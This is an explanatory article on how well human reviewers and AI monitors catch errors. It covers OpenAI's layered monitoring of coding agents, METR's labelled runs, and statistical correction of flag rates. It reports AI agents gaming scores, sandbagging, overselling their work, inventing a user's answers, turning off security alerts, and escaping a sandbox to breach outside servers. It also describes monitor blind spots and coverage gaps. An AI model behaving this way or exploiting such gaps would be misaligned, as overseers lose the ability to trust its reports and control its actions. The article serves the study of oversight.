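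Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% false positives, which is close but not quite the same, since staff might also cancel a correct alert about a police officer's pistol. Either way, one would expect alarm fatigue. But on the evening the teens were detained, the safety staff did their job well, and the harm came from someone who took an alert seriously after they had dismissed it.

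Omnilert and the superintendent at the time said the system had worked as intended, because it sent a possible threat to people for review. That fairly describes the software's task. But the company's staff had approved a false alert, and the wider system sent armed officers to a student with a snack.

The four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, whereas the inspector general said the principal missed it. The suit also alleges that the officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The students want damages and a ban on the district's use of Omnilert until it improves its training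 and procedures. Omnilert said it was sorry for the students' fear and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Developers must build these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

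Awareness alone may not protect reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong suggestions still lowered their scores.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a wrong match does the most harm. The rule doesn't require the two people to judge the faces before learning that the software has matched them, so the software's match may influence both of them.

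The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that Cooley, a law firm, dates to July 2026 postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards that turn such requirements into working procedures.

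### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys about 40 such policies. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and let governments adopt flawed algorithms on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green has since pointed out that overseers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, 2025).

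Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Green also wants the public to be able to review the decision.

In the experiment with hiring and lending professionals, human oversight did not prevent discrimination, which supports Green's first point. Other evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. The radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study corrected nearly half of the first readers' errors. In the bail trial, replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. In Baltimore County, every alert that Omnilert's staff forwarded could have sent police to a school if the safety office had not reviewed it.

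These results are a reason to keep human reviewers, but they don't justify using a system just because people review its output. Green's demand for evidence seems right, and an agency could meet much of it with a fairly cheap test. It could mix 100 flags known to be wrong and 100 known to be right into the reviewers' normal work, then publish how many of each they reject. The overall rejection rate would not be enough, since reviewers who reject 45 of each do no better than chance. Reviewers who reject 90 of the wrong flags and five of the right ones are catching the system's errors, as the law assumes they do.

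## When AI does the checking

An agency can test its reviewers on 200 flags because people have time to read that many cases. AI developers have far more to read. Their software agents write code, run commands and search files, sometimes for hours, and each session leaves a *transcript* of the agent's instructions, its actions and often its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. The company instead had a second model read the reasoning of the model being checked. That reasoning is in ordinary language and often makes the model's plan explicit.

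A *monitor* is a model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Like any detector, it has a precision and a recall. Some organisations also use a model as a *judge*, which takes over the human reviewer's job of deciding whether a case is real. Somebody then has to check the judge's decisions.

### What OpenAI's monitor found

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI watches the coding agents its staff use. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

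In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff had provoked misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" of sessions means 20 million, and a person needs five minutes to read each one, the job would take about 1.7 million hours, or over 2,000 people working full-time for the whole five months. The monitor reduced the work to about seven moderate alerts a day.

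OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately, and had found others that nobody reported. The value of this comparison depends on how many reports there were. If there were five, the lower 95% confidence limit on the monitor's recall for such cases is only 55%. With 20 reports the limit is 86%, and with 300 it is 99%.

Even 300 reports would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice, so the monitor could catch everything they report and still miss most subtle cases.

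The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall. If it catches 90% of scheming sessions, there is only a 1% chance that it would miss both of two such sessions. If it catches 1%, nearly 300 could have passed without an alert. Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

Users' responses can provide another source of evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of AI misbehaviour from these responses. This could reveal failures that no developer thought to look for, but presumably not those that users also miss.

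### Four layers of AI review

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI. The monitors' recall in those evaluations was therefore zero, regardless of how accurate they are when running.

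OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out an expanded system with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes what each one does:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Small classifiers that read patterns in the model's internal activity | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
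| **1** | A language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases |
| **2** | An AI investigator that reconstructs events and can run code | Cases that may need a response or further study |
| **3** | For sensitive work, a comparison with network logs and other outside records | Alerts to people |

The random 5% is an audit of unflagged cases, and AI makes it practical. In the running example, 5% of the unflagged cases is about 49,500, which would take people nearly 25,000 hours to read. The sample would contain about five of the 100 missed cases, each representing 20 missed cases.

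But an AI reviewer's mistakes can distort the estimate as easily as a person's. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary cases in the sample, it would produce about 495 false flags alongside the five real ones, and the later layers would have to filter out the false ones. OpenAI's most sensitive traffic, from frontier training and internal use of its coding agent Codex, skips the first layer and goes directly to the AI reviewer.

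OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents in the July incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the developers knew about the incident when they improved the system, so a live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Still, one success is weak evidence of recall, because OpenAI can't report the cases that everyone missed.

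False alarms also limit how people respond to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic can trigger pages only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. A correct alert can therefore go unanswered overnight. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

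According to the same article, OpenAI's October account includes no numerical detection rates. OpenAI does report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, though partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol.

Coverage also needs checking. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring. Outside testers later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a monitor reads only 90% of bad sessions and catches 90% of those, its overall recall is 81%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

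OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. To find them, OpenAI has auditor agents change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. This also lets OpenAI test whether its safeguards catch the misbehavior. AI can produce these planted cases in large numbers.

But a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though failure rates differed between tests and real use.

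### How monitors score on known cases

To measure a monitor's recall, a developer needs correctly labelled transcripts. In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks.

The labels mainly concern two kinds of behaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. One agent had to make a training script run faster, and submitted a link to the original model as if it had trained a new one. *Sandbagging* means doing badly on purpose.

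METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found a relevant behaviour in 1,676. On these reviewed runs, the best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

But most of the reviewed runs were bad. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, a monitor with the same error rates would flag 800 to 900 bad runs and 49,950 good ones in a million, a precision of under 2%. METR considers such monitors useful where people can review some false positives, and sees a lot of room for improvement where they can't.

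The recall estimate of 80% to 90% may also be too high. METR created 1,505 of the runs by instructing models to misbehave or by editing transcripts, and warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. The collection has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, which METR found through keyword searches, unusual scores and automatic classification, so subtle cheating that produced an ordinary score is probably underrepresented.

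Another 8,229 runs are presumed benign, but nobody has reviewed them thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, or about 490 runs. A perfect monitor tested on them would appear to have a false positive rate of 6%, and a developer who tried to lower that figure would teach the monitor to ignore real misbehaviour. METR avoids this by reporting results only for the reviewed runs.

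Scores also vary between sets of transcripts. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines several sets, the best monitor had an overall AUROC of 0.962. But the strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE (a set of coding examples) than on the other open-ended sources. A developer whose agents do the kind of work in MALT can therefore expect weaker detection than the overall score suggests.

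In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported a study in which AI caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones. Its precision was therefore 40%, almost five times as high as in the running example. At half an hour per flag, reviewers would spend about 75 minutes for each real case, less than in many fraud departments.

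The workload could still become unmanageable where bad runs are less common. If they were ten times rarer, precision would fall to about 6%. A company with millions of sessions a month would need a much lower false positive rate, more reviewers, or another layer of AI between the monitor and them.

### Did the agent cheat or just fail?

An agent that reports success on an unfinished task may have cheated or made an honest mistake. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can distinguish the two.

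The agents had to match orders with delivery records. They could see a score, the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. An agent could raise the score dishonestly by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without supporting evidence.

One agent might process all six of its orders but get three wrong, while another processes three correctly and removes the rest from its list. Both would have a visible score of 100%, though each processed only half of its orders correctly. To tell such cases apart, Kezendirane replayed each agent's recorded actions and then undid any manipulation. Restoring the removed orders lowers the second agent's score to 50%, while the first agent's score stays at 100% because it has no manipulation to undo.

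This gave Kezendirane a reference standard that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. In 60 runs by a small model, there were 14 attempts to manipulate the score, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. (The other two runs contained only a different kind of manipulation, and Kezendirane left them out.) The monitors read the full record plus a list of suspicious changes:

| Monitor | Manipulation attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
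|---|---:|---:|
| **Small model, told to look for two specific actions** | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| **Small model, told to look for any unearned rise in the score** | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| **Larger model, two specific actions** | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| **Larger model, any unearned rise** | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| **Two fixed rules, no AI** | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the instructions moved the small model from one kind of error to the other. The larger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was better at telling cheating from failure, although 14 attempts are too few to measure how much better.

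The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for these two kinds of manipulation. A developer who knows a particular trick should probably check for it with ordinary code and use AI to look for others.

But AI also struggled with unfamiliar tricks. Kezendirane scripted agents that raised their score by completing extra, easy orders from outside the task. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the five runs, and none of 25 more in a second test, even when told that any unearned rise counted as manipulation. The small model's verdicts were all correct, flagging all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. When it also got the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs as well.

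Automatic reference standards can also be wrong. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), two apparent false positives from a review turned out to be real reward hacks that an automatic audit had missed. The review made no false accusations in the other 38 runs, but with so few runs, the true false accusation rate could be as high as 9.1%.

The audit missed 38 reward hacks. The median difference between measured and true reward was 0.01 in these hacks and 0.08 in the ones the audit caught. An evaluator who treated the audit as ground truth would have penalised a monitor for finding the subtlest cases.

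Better evidence about what the agent did can prevent some of these errors. Kezendirane cites BenchShield, a reward-hacking detector that uses evidence from the infrastructure an agent runs on and is 96% accurate. OpenAI's fourth layer similarly compares an agent's transcript with network logs. METR warns that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from transcripts, because an agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer can leave the same record as one that doesn't know the right answer.

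Nobody can tell from a log alone whether an agent meant to do wrong. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, covered them too. Anyone can confirm that it turned the alerts off, but whether this was misbehaviour or a misunderstanding depends on the definition of misbehaviour. Kezendirane's labels also record what an agent did, so they can't be used to distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

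Studies define reward hacking very differently. *RH-Detect* instructs its monitors to count sandbagging and flattery of evaluators, while one of Kezendirane's prompts limits the term to two specific actions. A monitor's verdict on a transcript could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Test collections can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. To measure that, a group of researchers had an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions, from a public dataset and from their own work. The judge looked for agents overselling their work, by making it sound more complete or better tested than it was, and for agents weakening or skipping a review of their work without permission. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of review in 1.9%.

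In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a plan, but its tool for asking questions was broken and all 16 questions went unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a less clear case, an agent listed a new menu link among the things it had verified, although the link was on a page behind a login that it couldn't get past. The judge's instructions give this as an example of real but not severe overselling, where repeated judgements could go either way.

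To build the judge, the researchers described each behaviour to a model, which expanded the description into detailed instructions that they then reviewed and rewrote by hand. They ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the ones it called severe, compared its answers with a small set of human labels, and revised the instructions again. Finally, they had a second model from another company argue that each severe case was innocent and decide whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements.

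These checks mainly guard against false positives. The second model saw only cases the first had called severe, so it couldn't find any the first had missed. A hundred random sessions would also contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to measure recall.

When the measured rate is near 2%, even a good judge's errors can distort it. A judge that caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions would flag 1.9% of all sessions when the true rate was only 1.0%. The second model probably removed many such errors, but we can't tell how many remain from the 1.9% alone. That figure also depends heavily on whose sessions are in the dataset. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules, while many other sessions had no review for the agent to weaken.

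A 2% rate across 20 million sessions would be 400,000 cases, whereas OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. OpenAI's agents may behave better, or its monitor may miss more, but different definitions alone could explain much of the gap. An agent's false claim to have run its tests might count as severe overselling in one system but not trigger a security alert in the other. The two rates can't be compared without a set of sessions that both systems have judged.

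### Correcting the AI's count with a human sample

An organisation doesn't have to choose between an AI that reads everything with some errors and people who read a small sample carefully. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The AI judges every session, people judge a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the AI's overall rate:

estimate = A + (h − a)

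Here A is the share of all sessions that the AI flags, h is the share of the sample that people count as real, and a is the share of the sample that the AI counts as real.

Suppose the AI flags 2.0% of 100,000 sessions. People read a random 1,000, of which the AI flagged 20. They confirm 12 of the 20 and find one real case that the AI missed, for a total of 13. The estimated rate of real cases is 2.0% + (1.3% − 2.0%), or 1.3%.

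The people's sample alone would also give 1.3%, because the AI happened to flag the same share of the sample as of all the sessions. The benefit is in the precision of the estimate. The standard error from the human sample alone is

√(0.013 × 0.987 / 1,000) = 0.36 percentage points

With prediction-powered inference, the uncertainty comes mostly from the sessions on which people and the AI disagree. There are nine of these, eight false flags and one missed case. The variance of the difference is 0.009 − 0.007², or about 0.00895. Adding the small uncertainty in the AI's own rate gives

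√(0.00895 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000) = 0.30 percentage points

Having an AI read 100,000 sessions brought a modest gain. Without it, people would have had to read about 1,400 sessions instead of 1,000 to get the same precision.

The gain is small because real cases are rare, and there are almost as many disagreements (nine) as real cases (13). If half of all sessions were real cases and people and the AI still disagreed on only nine in 1,000, the method would reduce the standard error from about 1.6 points to 0.34.

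When real cases are very rare, the simple version can even make the estimate worse. In the running example, the detector flags 1.09% of all cases, but only 0.1% of all cases are real. A human sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.10 points. Adding the detector's verdicts would raise the standard error to 0.32 points, because chance variation in the number of false flags would be larger than the number of real cases in the sample.

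The remedy is to give the AI's part less weight:

estimate = h + λ(A − a)

A weight λ of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 leaves the AI out. When people read only a small fraction of the sessions, the best weight is roughly the share of flagged sessions that are real cases minus the share of unflagged sessions that are real cases. When real cases are rare, this is almost the same as the AI's precision. In the coding example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error from 0.30 to 0.24. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.08 and the standard error is just under 0.10, so the detector doesn't harm the estimate but doesn't help it much either.

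People can often get a better estimate by sampling flagged and unflagged sessions separately and reading more of the flagged ones, but the cases the AI missed are still hard to count. If about one in every 1,000 unflagged sessions is a missed case, people who read a random 500 of the 98,000 unflagged sessions will find none about 60% of the time, and finding just one would add 196 sessions to the estimate.

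The correction would fail if reviewers showed automation bias. If they saw the flags and simply accepted all 20 in the original sample of 1,000, they would count 21 real cases instead of 13, and the "corrected" rate would be 2.1%.

When the developers replace the AI judge, they can run the new version on the same 1,000 sessions and calculate a new correction without anyone rereading them. People will need to read a new sample for next month's sessions, because the agents and their tasks may have changed.
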